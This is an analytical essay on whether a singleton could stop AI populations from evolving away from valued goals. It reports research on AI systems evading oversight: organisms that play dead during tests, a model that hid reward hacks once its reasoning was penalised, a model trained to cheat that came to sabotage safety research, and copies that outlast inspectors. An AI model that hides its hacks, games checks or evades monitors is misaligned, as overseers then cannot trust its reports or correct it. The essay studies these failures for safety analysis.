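The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources without a dominant agent. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit the number of fishing licences and divided the water into numbered spots, spaced so that they wouldn't interfere with each other's fishing. They drew lots for their starting places, and every day each fisher moved over by one spot, so over a year everybody had a turn at the good places. The fishers monitored and enforced the scheme themselves.

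The fishers were few, met constantly and could see one another's boats, whereas a developer or a state can copy a program in private. A rival that misses the deception may never catch up. Large-scale agreements do exist, such as the international campaign against CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, but giving up CFCs did not put any country at risk of conquest.

Assadi identifies two obstacles that would remain even if all parties were rational. One is private information. The United States, for example, may find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without revealing how to destroy them. Reliable lie detection, or cryptographic proofs that reveal one fact and nothing else, might help.

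The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The favoured country is now stronger and can demand more. The other country, foreseeing this, may prefer to fight immediately. To discourage either side from breaking the agreement, each could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it did so. Or the two could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce the agreement automatically.

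A programming contest in 2015 showed why rivals might not trust a machine they had built together. Contestants had to write software for an imaginary disarmament inspection. The software was supposed to check whether an object resembled a real nuclear weapon, but it had to cheat while looking innocent to expert readers. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a weapon. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

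Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this by showing each other their code and altering themselves so they can't break a promise. Assadi is not convinced. If such systems resemble today's neural networks, their weights may be as hard for them to read and rewrite as brains are for people, and future technology might favour deception over transparency.

Coordination would also be easier if the parties wanted the same things. Policy disagreements may come mostly from different beliefs about facts, which better social science could resolve, and moral views might converge as people reflect on them. Greater wealth might also help, because rich people value each additional dollar less and have more to lose by fighting for it. Assadi treats these as possibilities rather than forecasts. The effect of wealth depends on human psychology and need not hold for machines. A locust, which values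 consumption without limit, would still want more however wealthy it became.

Coordination may not be a real alternative to a singleton. Assadi notes that the line between a world government and strong coordination can be unclear, as it was for the United States between 1781 and 1789, when it was a loose confederation of states. Bostrom's definition of a singleton also covers a stable alliance or a self-enforcing code. An agreement on a single issue, such as CFCs, is not a singleton, because it gives nobody control over taxation or territory. But to control the evolution of machines, the parties to an agreement would have to detect hidden copies, punish cheats and stop members from leaving once they had gained an advantage. They would then have much of a singleton's power to defend its supremacy. The example of the fishers therefore doesn't refute Bostrom's claim, largely because he defines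 "singleton" so broadly.

### Defence as the real exception

A strong advantage for defence is a more serious problem for Bostrom's argument, because it removes the need for coordination. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean still live much as their ancestors did. Before ocean-going ships, farmers could not reach such islands, so it made no difference that farming could feed more people. A power behind an equally effective barrier could tax its As forever. It would keep what it had, even as it became a tiny part of the world economy.

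Space might eventually provide such barriers. The expansion of the universe will put distant groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, and defending a star may take fewer resources than conquering it. Assadi regards both the balance of future weapons and people's willingness to wait as uncertain. Galaxy groups will also take tens of billions of years to become isolated, so a power that relied on their isolation would have to survive competition until then.

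A power with a perfect defence would still control only its own evolution. It could protect its composers but not stop a neighbour from filling another galaxy with tireless workers. So preserving some eudaemonic life may not require a singleton, but controlling evolution everywhere does, at least in Bostrom's broad sense of the term.

### A lower bound on the chance of losing control

Assadi turns the three conditions into a calculation. If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three are absent, its probability must be at least

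P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the other two)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Assadi leaves the numbers to the reader. For illustration, take a 60% chance that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 600 have no world government. Of these, 360 also lack strong coordination, and of those, 216 lack a strong defensive advantage too. The lower bound is therefore 21.6%.

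The true probability could be higher because a condition can hold without helping. For example, a world government might not try to steer evolution, or it might collapse.

The failures are also likely to be correlated. The distrust that prevents a world government would probably also prevent lesser agreements, so someone who thinks coordination has a 60% chance of failing in general should put the chance higher in a world that has failed to unite. If that figure rises to 80% and the others stay at 60%, the bound becomes 28.8%. Multiplying three unconditional guesses will therefore probably give too low an answer.

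The result depends on the assumption that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. If there is a 20% chance that something else would, perhaps because selection turns out to be weak, the minimum drops from 21.6% to about 17%. Assadi also notes that the estimate should be reduced to account for the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to uncontrolled AI first. If that chance is 10%, 21.6% becomes 19.4%.

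Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the danger. Someone who considered the three conditions equally likely to fail would have to put each chance of failure below about 21.5% to bring the bound under 1%. They would need to be at least 78.5% sure of a world government, which may not sound extreme, but also equally sure that powers which had failed to form one would coordinate in some other way, and that defence would be strong if they did not.

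### How a singleton could arise

#### Voluntary merger

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One reason is that political units have tended to grow over history, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and regional alliances. Shocks have sometimes sped this up, as when the League of Nations and the United Nations were formed after world wars. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, but encryption could hinder one that relied on central control.

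Assadi sees a similar trend in biology, from single cells to animals and then to animal societies. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a world government that lasted a million years would exist for a thousandth of that time.

Existing international bodies also have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it decides they are trying to build weapons, but a country that wants weapons badly enough can do without it. Assadi warns, however, against considering only institutions that already exist. In the year 600, someone wondering who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Byzantine and Persian empires, and would have missed the rise of Islam.

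#### Conquest

A country whose economy suddenly outgrew the rest could also impose a world government. During the industrial revolution, Britain's share of the world economy rose from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from a 15% share, roughly that of China or the United States, to perhaps 95%. That seems too high, because Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same factor would take a country from 15% to about 76%. Reaching 95% would require relative growth of about 108-fold. A country might be able to conquer the others with a share below 95%. However, several countries could also accelerate together, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

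Military power also depends on more than wealth. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery near Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. If one country suddenly became able to block all nuclear missiles and no other could, it might conquer the world without any economic lead.

If the permanent alliances Bostrom imagines were possible, the coalition that won a general war would in effect be a singleton. He argues that creating a singleton directly would reach the same result with less waste and less risk of conflict, but he leaves open whether anyone should work towards one now.

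#### A first mover

A single developer could also gain such a lead in AI that nobody else could catch up. Tyler, in *The Second Superintelligence*, expects this to happen. The first superintelligent machine would have a reason to stop a second from establishing itself, because an agent with different goals is a potential threat to its own goals. It could do so if it was far more capable than anyone else and could spread quickly. If a company built the first machine, Tyler expects the company to sell it to a government, or the machine to infiltrate and control the government.

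Companies have similar reasons to eliminate their competitors, yet many companies still exist. Tyler attributes this to regulators, who block mergers and forbid cartels. They do this by uncovering secret cooperation, which would be much harder if a company had a superintelligent machine to conceal it.

Tyler also thinks rivals would struggle to copy the winner. A developer can keep a program on its own servers, where competitors can't inspect it, and so rely on secrecy instead of patents. Even robots sold to the public would reveal little, since their small brains need not contain the main system's best methods.

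Tyler admits two exceptions. Two superintelligences might arrive at about the same time, and then each would probably try to defeat the other. Or academics or an open-source project might release the technology, and many would compete for a long time before one drew ahead. Tyler considers both unlikely, and he doubts that a superintelligence would come from an open release partly because building one is so complex. If two equally strong machines could make binding promises, however, both might do better by dividing the world's resources than by fighting. Their agreement could itself become a singleton that neither machine ruled alone.

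#### Hanson's doubts

In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson is sceptical of the idea that a lone machine with no internal conflicts will remake the universe to suit its values. He thinks competition among firms, cultures, empires and political factions explains the overall trends of history better than planning does, although people and organisations have always made plans and many of these affected the details. He attributes the present enthusiasm for global planning to rising wealth, which he believes is returning people to the attitudes of foragers, who made important decisions by consensus.

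It is also hard to keep overruling competition. Hanson thinks large, complex structures decay over time, including world governments. A world government strong enough to manage competition on Earth would probably forbid interstellar colonies, because distant colonies could escape its control. Civilisation would then have nowhere else to continue when the government decayed. This is a reason to doubt that a singleton would last, but little reason to think that none will form. A reader replied that competition among states armed with doomsday weapons can't go on forever either, which makes planning look more attractive.

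### How far ahead the leader is

Tyler's argument depends on one organisation getting well ahead of the others. In late 2026, none had done so with its public models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shared the top of the index in November.

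When Epoch tested both models on tasks from its own work, neither met the standard it expects of its employees. A close overall score on the index can hide a clearer lead in one subject. Lee compared the previous models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Fable 5.1 164, although Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. That lead could be important because software engineering may matter more than mathematics for self-improvement.

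According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, in the first months of 2026. At that rate of two points a month, Lee's overall gap between the leading companies equalled only about one month of progress.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on a different index, counting from the day a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the lag at release is fairer for comparing models over time. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95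 for Kimi K3. These figures show no sign that the gap is widening.

Open models lag closed ones by longer in cybersecurity, which may be the field that matters most for shutting out rivals. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. A developer with such a lead might be better at breaking into competitors' computers and at protecting its own.

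This evidence counts against Tyler's forecast, since capable open-weight models are close to the exception he thought unlikely. But the comparisons cover only public models, and a company could have a much stronger one in private, as Raschka also notes. They also concern systems that can't yet prevent anyone from building a competitor, and a machine that could do so might appear while the gap was still only a few months.

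Whether a lead of a few months would be decisive depends on the pace of progress. If research output doubled every year, a developer 93 days ahead would have about 1.2 times the output of its nearest rival. If output doubled every month, it would have nearly nine times as much, and if it doubled every week, about 10,000 times as much. A lead that is harmless now could therefore become decisive if progress sped up.

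AI progress appears to be speeding up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do all the work of improving AI, less than a year away.

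Doubling the pace is very far from doubling output every week. Acceleration also favours a singleton most if one developer gains more from it than its rivals. If one company progresses at twice the old pace and its closest rival at one and a half times, the company's lead grows in a year by six months of progress at the old pace. If both progress at twice the old pace, a three-month lead remains three months, though each month contains more progress.

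Nobody outside the companies can yet tell which of these is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. Tyler expected this kind of secrecy. A company that hides its best methods makes it harder for competitors to catch up, and for outsiders to notice if those competitors are falling behind.

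### The danger of permanent oppression

Even if only a singleton could control evolution, creating one might still be a mistake. Bostrom warns that it could increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Trying to establish a singleton by force could also start a war, and in some situations trying to prevent one could be dangerous.

When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and those who stay can see that life is better elsewhere. Inventions from abroad may also reach it eventually. None of this could happen under a world state, because there would be no other states. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global tyranny could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more stable, because banning all change is easier for rulers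 than working out which changes would threaten them.

Without competitors, a good singleton could spend resources on music, but a bad one could also survive its mistakes. If ten independent powers each had a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny, on average one would, but the chance that all ten would is one in ten billion. A singleton with the same risk would have a 10% chance of putting everyone under tyranny. If surveillance and control over people's minds became good enough to prevent any internal challenge, as Bostrom thinks they might, nobody could ever correct a bad outcome.

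Assadi suggests that it may be better to promote coordination among many powers than to promote a world government. Coordination would reduce the danger only if the powers remained independent enough to resist one another, but that independence would also make their agreement easier to break. Bostrom proposes that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could compare them and learn from their failures. A bad singleton would have strong reasons not to allow that variety.

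## How a singleton could set the fitness function, and how it could fail

Suppose the rulers of a singleton want eudaemonic agents, such as conscious machines that enjoy music and friendship, to remain common. No rival can overtake the singleton, but its inhabitants still compete for computers and energy. Bostrom sees only two ways to keep that competition from eliminating the eudaemonic agents. The singleton can prevent machines that care only about growth from arising, or it can change the fitness function so that such machines no longer outgrow the rest.

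### Why prevention is not enough

Random copying errors would be fairly easy to prevent. A computer can check a copy against the original several times before running it. Engineers could also encrypt a self-replicating machine's control system so that almost any random change would make it useless.

New types of mind can arise without copying errors, though. Uploads that share modules may produce combinations with unexpected properties, and an upgrade to one ability may affect others. A mind can also change as it grows up and learns, or encounter an idea that persuades it to work without rest. To prevent all of this, the singleton would have to forbid experiments, upgrades and social reform, and Bostrom finds such a static society undesirable in itself.

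Prevention would also come too late. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would happily give up leisure to make more. The singleton would have to remove every such person, and Bostrom can't see a practical and ethical way to do that. Missing a few would defeat the policy, since even a very rare type A eventually overtakes B. He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main policy, but would keep it for particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems whose goals are hostile to human values.

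### Changing what pays

Bostrom rejects the objection that changing the fitness function would mean propping up the weak. Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already influence who leaves the most descendants, so no type is strong or weak independently of the society it lives in.

The singleton need not favour eudaemonic agents everywhere. Bostrom expects many other agents to be harmless or useful, much as other species are useful to people. He aims to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. Robots that own property but feel nothing could help if they enlarged the whole economy.

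The crudest tool is a ban, for example on outsourcing mental functions to rented modules. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, because a tax leaves outsourcing in place where it is most productive. Suppose renting a module saves an upload 30% of the cost of doing its accounts but only 2% of the cost of writing its letters. A ban would eliminate both savings. With a 5% tax on rent, the upload would still rent the accounting module but write its own letters.

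Bostrom also mentions limiting what non-eudaemonic agents may own, guaranteeing property rights, and prohibiting the creation of agents with psychopathic tendencies. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under central human control, which must be "absolute and complete". A singleton could also try to control copying this completely by requiring a permit for every copy.

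### A tax on type A

Type A grows by 10% a period and type B by 9%, because B spends part of its income on music. Suppose the singleton takes a fraction t of A's holdings at the end of each period. A's growth factor is then 1.10 × (1 − t), which equals B's growth factor of 1.09 when

t = 0.01 / 1.10 ≈ 0.91%

That is a tenth of what A earned during the period. If the singleton spends the money on something that helps neither type multiply, both types grow by 9% and keep their existing shares.

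A smaller levy is enough if the singleton pays the money to the Bs and they reinvest it, because the payment speeds up B while the levy slows down A. When the two types hold equal amounts, a levy of 0.45% brings both to 9.5%. In general, the levy that keeps the shares steady is

t = s × (a − b) / (1 + a)

where a and b are the two growth rates before the levy and s is B's share of all holdings. The table gives the required levy for several growth rates of A, with B's always at 9%.

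| A's growth | Money spent on neither type | Paid to B, which holds half | Paid to B, which holds a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0.46% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.91% | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| 12% | 2.68% | 1.34% | 0.27% |
| 20% | 9.17% | 4.58% | 0.92% |

The tax rate falls as the Bs become rarer, since many taxpayers then support few recipients. It rises as the gap in growth between the As and Bs widens, so a singleton whose As keep improving their own designs would have to keep raising the rate.

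Paying the Bs also limits the effect of mistakes. Suppose the singleton sets the levy at 0.45% and never changes it. B's share then moves towards one half from any starting point, because the smaller B's holdings are, the larger the payments are relative to them. If A's actual growth rate is 10.2%, an error of 0.2 points, B's share settles at about 42% instead. But if the singleton spends the money on neither type, the same error makes the ratio of As to Bs double about every 380 periods, without limit. If the population doubles once a day, each doubling of the ratio takes under two months.

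The Bs can end up richer under a low levy than under a high one. At 0.09%, B's share settles at a tenth and everyone grows by 9.9% per period. At 0.45%, it settles at half and everyone grows by 9.5%. If two such economies start at the same size, the Bs under the lower levy are poorer at first but richer after about 441 periods. Bostrom's property-owning robots would help in the same way. The advantage requires room to grow, because on fixed hardware a smaller share always means fewer machines.

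### What the singleton has to measure

To set this levy, the singleton has to know how much each agent owns, how fast each type grows, and which type each agent belongs to. If it instead gave half of all copying permits to Bs, it could fix their share without knowing any growth rates, though it would have to find every copy made without a permit. A limit on ownership also works without knowing growth rates, but As that reach it have little reason to produce more.

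All of these tools require the singleton to tell a B from an A, which may be the hardest part. A eudaemonic agent is conscious and values music for its own sake, but a tax office can observe only the music. Suppose the law treats any machine that publishes a song each period as a B. A type C could then appear that feels nothing and writes its songs by formula at a tenth of the cost. It collects the same subsidy as B and grows by about 0.9 points more a period, so in the long run the subsidy goes to Cs, and the law favours the cheapest way of producing songs instead of the eudaemonic life it was meant to favour.

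Researchers met this problem long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolving programs satisfied a criterion in ways their designers had not intended. In one, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because a falling tower moves fast. Sims then gave each creature time to collapse before measuring its speed.

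Sims could see the towers fall and could rerun the experiment, but a singleton might not notice for a long time that its composers were empty. By then, they might own most of its resources.

### Traits that change together

A singleton could measure one trait perfectly and still get a population it did not want. Plant and animal breeders predict the result of selection with the breeder's equation:

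R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. R, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring keep. Suppose machines score 50 on average on a test of honesty, and the singleton lets only a group averaging 60 reproduce. S is then 10 points. If the heritability is 0.4, R is 4 points and the next generation averages 54.

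The breeder's equation is a special case of the Price equation. The Price equation's first term, selection, contributes the full 10 points. Its second, transmission, subtracts 6, because the chosen machines owed part of their scores to luck or easy questions, which their offspring don't inherit. Unlike the Price equation, the breeder's equation can make predictions, because it adds the assumption that heritability will be about the same as in earlier generations.

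Machines that design their successors may break this assumption. If every machine makes its successor 5 points less honest than inheritance alone would, the average falls to 49 despite the selection. The singleton would have to select much more strongly to keep honesty where it was.

Selecting for one trait also changes any other trait that tends to be inherited with it. Breeders call this a correlated response. For two traits x and y, it is

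R_y = k × R_x

where k is how much more of y a machine inherits, on average, for each extra point of x. Let x be ability and y be skill at evading inspection, and let k be 0.5. If selection raises average ability by 4 points a generation, evasion rises by 2, although nobody selects for it. After ten generations, ability is up by 40 points and evasion by 20, provided that k and the response stay the same.

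In Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, selection for short answers removed correct ones in the same way. *Evolvable AI* also warns of a correlated response, in which selecting for cognitive ability may weaken human control. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, describe a trade-off between a system's usefulness and people's control over it.

According to the breeder's equation, that claim is true only if k is greater than zero, and nobody has measured k for AI systems. Boudry's example of chess computers suggests that k can be close to zero for narrow programs. Even if k is large, a singleton can select for ability and against evasion at the same time, as long as some able machines are easy to control. Ability would then improve more slowly, and the singleton would have to measure evasion, which is difficult because machines that are good at evading inspection will not appear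 evasive.

Models that consider one trait at a time miss this problem. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* analyses selection among language-model training recipes that differ in how strongly a later stage of training exposes the model to new kinds of task. If recipes with more exposure do better, selection makes them more common. The analysis assumes that a recipe's success depends only on this exposure and never falls as exposure increases. The paper notes that more exposure can backfire if the added tasks fit the evaluation badly, or if training improves performance on a stand-in for the real target while worsening performance on the target itself.

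Traits can also be linked within a single model. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that a model trained to cheat infers that it should act like the sort of person who cheats, and so takes on that person's other traits. If this is right, such links could also be useful, because training a model to be honest at one task might make it more honest at others. But a singleton could not assume that an undesirable trait would stay within the task where it first appeared.

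Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it across several training procedures and models. A singleton would need a similar tool for whole populations of machines, and it would have to cover traits the singleton had not thought to select.

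### Selection for evading controls

Any rule that reduces one type's fitness gives an advantage to members of that type that can escape it. Suppose the singleton takes 0.91% of A's holdings each period and spends the money on neither type. As that pay the tax now grow by 9%, the same rate as Bs. An A that hides all its wealth still grows by 10%, so tax evaders take over as quickly as the As would have without a tax.

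Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that enable escape, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research puts it. They compare this to bacteria and pests evolving resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.

Suppose ten million unauthorised copies of a program are at large. Each makes one more copy of itself every round, and inspectors then delete 90% of all copies, so the population shrinks to a fifth of its size each round. But ten of the original copies belong to a variant that inspectors catch only 40% of the time, and these grow by 20% a round. After nine rounds fewer than 60 copies are left, and nine out of ten of them are evasive. The inspectors may think they have nearly won, but after about 67 more rounds there are ten million copies again, nearly all of them evasive.

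Control does not have to be perfect to avoid this. In the example, any variant that inspectors catch more than half the time will die out, so the inspectors succeed if no variant can get below that rate, or if they delete the whole population before one appears. Humans eliminated smallpox with a vaccination campaign that did not reach everyone, but Boudry points out that it is the only infectious disease people have eradicated in centuries of trying. Machines that can study the inspectors and redesign themselves would probably get around controls faster than a virus could.

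Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to evade a test. Charles Ofria was studying populations of self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system run each new mutant in a separate test environment and delete it if it copied itself faster than its ancestor. This worked for a while, but then the programs began copying themselves faster. They had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test environment's inputs, so they appeared to be dead during the test.

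Ofria made the inputs in the test environment look like the ordinary ones. The programs then evolved to randomly skip, some of the time, the things that sped up their copying. A program that skips them half the time has an even chance of looking slow in a single test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast each lineage copied itself in its normal environment and deleting any program that became faster than its ancestors.

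These programs were tiny and could not understand that they were being tested, but blind mutation and an imperfect test were enough for them to evolve a way around the test. The solution depended on Ofria being able to observe every program in a small world all the time. A singleton would need almost as complete surveillance to use the same method, and that would increase the danger of permanent oppression that Bostrom warns about.

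### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

A similar thing can happen while a single model is in training. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model is cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any model Google released, in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to this written reasoning.

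According to passages quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Counting those words would therefore have been a misleading way to measure hacking. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

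If the 26% increase is a fair measure of all hacking, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Of these, the number the model did not mention rose roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Google also made a comparable run in which the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the rise in unmentioned hacks.

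Google was training one model by adjusting its weights. No lineages competed, so the case is not evidence that AI populations already evolve to evade control. It is still relevant to a singleton, because training and selection both favour whatever scores well, and a machine can improve its score either by behaving better or by giving less evidence of how it behaves. A singleton that punishes agents for what they admit will therefore tend to get agents that admit less, whether it trains them or selects among them.

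### Selection inside the singleton

In *One Big Organism*, Tyler doubts that natural selection would end completely even if all organisms fused into one, because selection also happens inside bodies. A developing animal produces many more cells than it keeps, and the surplus cells die or the body kills them. Tyler finds this kind of selection much less objectionable, because cells don't suffer and many destroy themselves for the benefit of the whole. He thinks a merged organism could keep such selection low by avoiding damage and preventing variation among its parts.

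Larger units have reduced selection among their parts before. In what biologists call the major evolutionary transitions, separate cells became animals, and solitary insects became colonies. *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains that after such a transition, the parts can reproduce only as part of the whole. This reduces differences in fitness among the parts, and selection can begin to act on the wholes instead.

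A singleton could use this arrangement by making every copy itself, and making the same number of each type. All types would then have the same fitness, the covariance in the Price equation would be zero, and selection would stop. The population could still change through redesign. But the singleton would lose the benefits of selection, because bad designs would multiply as fast as good ones. Somebody would have to find and remove the bad ones, and that person's judgement would become the new fitness criterion.

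#### Parasites and useful partners

Parasites would be harder to keep out. They adapt quickly to their hosts' weaknesses and can kill hosts far larger than themselves. Tyler notes that a host normally gains nothing by fighting parasites once they are only a minor nuisance, so it never eliminates them. Complex engineered systems also seem prone to infection, though Tyler thinks an organism that made exterminating its parasites a priority might succeed. In a singleton, a parasite might be a program that runs on other agents' computing time, like the ones in Tierra that used their neighbours' copying routines. A program that took a millionth of that time would hardly be worth investigating, but a large population of such programs would continue to evolve.

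Symbionts, which live with a host and benefit it, are dangerous for a different reason. Tyler warns that if the host does not control their reproduction, their evolution could rival or outstrip the host's. Type A is such a symbiont in the low-tax economy, where its productivity makes the Bs rich. Tyler expects an organism that wanted to end natural selection to stop its symbionts from evolving, or at least to restrict them severely. That would protect the Bs but also limit the improvements that made the As worth keeping.

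#### The comparison with cancer

Cancer is an example of part of the body escaping control. Healthy cells divide only when they receive the right signals. A mutant cell that divides without them leaves more daughter cells than its neighbours, so selection within the body favours it, even if the tumour eventually kills the body and itself. The tumour's cells keep mutating, and a drug that kills most of them can leave resistant cells that regrow the tumour, like the evasive copies in the earlier example.

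Animals nevertheless keep most such cells in check for decades, partly because selection has also acted on whole animals. Animals that died of tumours when young left no offspring, so over hundreds of millions of years the surviving lineages evolved better defences. Each new animal also starts from a single cell, so its cells are nearly identical at first and it normally doesn't inherit its parent's tumours.

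A singleton would have neither of these advantages. There would be no population of singletons in which those with good defences could replace those without, so its designers would have to get the defences right without a history of such selection. It also would not start again from a single cell every few decades. It might imitate a fresh start by regularly replacing its agents with copies of a verified master version, but this would erase whatever the agents had learned and work only if nobody had tampered with the master version.

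Unlike cells, however, a singleton can plan its defences. It could keep records of descent, as Rana and Singh recommend for present AI systems, and stop an unusually fast-growing line while it was still small. It would have to do this reliably for as long as it lasted. If it had a billion agents, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance per round of founding a line that escaped all controls, one such line would arise every thousand rounds on average.

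#### Factions

The most dangerous part of a singleton may be one that has a say in the singleton's rules. Bostrom accepts that a stable singleton must regulate its internal affairs so that no development can overturn its constitution. He suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents, perhaps with a ban on creating the most dangerous types. But those who gain or lose by the tax codes will try to influence whoever writes them.

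This changes the choice between a high and a low levy. With a levy of 0.09%, the Bs eventually become richer than they would at 0.45%, but the As hold nine tenths of all resources. If political influence follows wealth even loosely, the As can repeal the levy, and the Bs' share then shrinks again as it did at the start. A levy of 0.45% slows the Bs' growth but leaves them with half of all resources, and they may need that much to keep the levy in force. A singleton could separate votes from wealth, but As that can copy themselves easily might then outvote the Bs, unless the singleton also controlled copying or gave copies no vote.

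Government departments could become factions too. If an inspectorate's budget grows with the number of violations it finds, it does better when some violations continue. If several inspectorates compete for funds, the ones that grow may be those best at seeming necessary. The officials need not want this, just as the agents in the token market did not want to give wrong answers.

Tyler expects a merged organism to stay free from competition only until it breaks up into parts that compete with one another again. The break-up might not be visible from outside, because a singleton could keep its name, borders and monopoly of force while its departments competed like rival states. Its policies would then increasingly reflect whatever helped a department to grow.

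## Whether a goal could survive endless copying and self-modification

A department that outgrows all the others may replace the singleton's goal with its own. But the goal can also change without a rival. A machine might copy it incorrectly, or learn and redesign itself until it pursues a different one. Even a singleton free of factions and parasites would face both dangers for as long as it lasted.

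### Copying without errors

Copying error is the easier problem. Suppose a machine stores its goal as a long string of bits and keeps five copies. Between checks, each bit in each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted. At each check, the machine compares the copies and restores the majority value of each bit. This fails only if at least three copies are corrupt at the same bit. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the probability for any given bit is roughly 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. With seven copies, it is about one in three million.

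In a goal of a billion bits, however, five copies would still leave about 10,000 errors after one check. Checking more often greatly reduces the errors. If the 1% risk builds up over a year and the machine checks every day, three of the five copies will rarely go wrong at the same bit between checks, and the chance of a wrong vote on a given bit falls to about one in 13 billion a year.

Real memory is far more reliable than this. A bit in an ordinary memory chip has roughly a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day. If a machine keeps five copies of a petabyte (8,000 trillion bits) and checks them daily, the chance that the majority vote is wrong for even one bit in a billion years is about one in 10,000. To guard against fires and earthquakes, the machine could keep five copies at each of five sites. If each site has a one in 1,000 chance of being destroyed on any day, and the machine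 rebuilds it by the next day, the chance of losing all five sites at once in a billion years is about 0.04%.

This takes 25 times as much storage as a single copy. That is a small burden for a few crucial files, such as a constitution and the minds of the judges who interpret it, but a power that protected all its data this way would be at a disadvantage against rivals that did not.

The figures also assume that errors affect each copy independently. A faulty copying program could put the same mistake into all five, and an intruder who altered three of them would win the vote.

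### Replicators that cannot evolve

A replicator could keep its control system encrypted and decrypt the instructions before use, an idea Bostrom credits to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. With a suitable cipher, changing one bit of the encrypted text scrambles a whole block of instructions, so a random mutation produces nonsense instead of a slightly different machine. In Tierra, by contrast, programs with random errors usually still ran.

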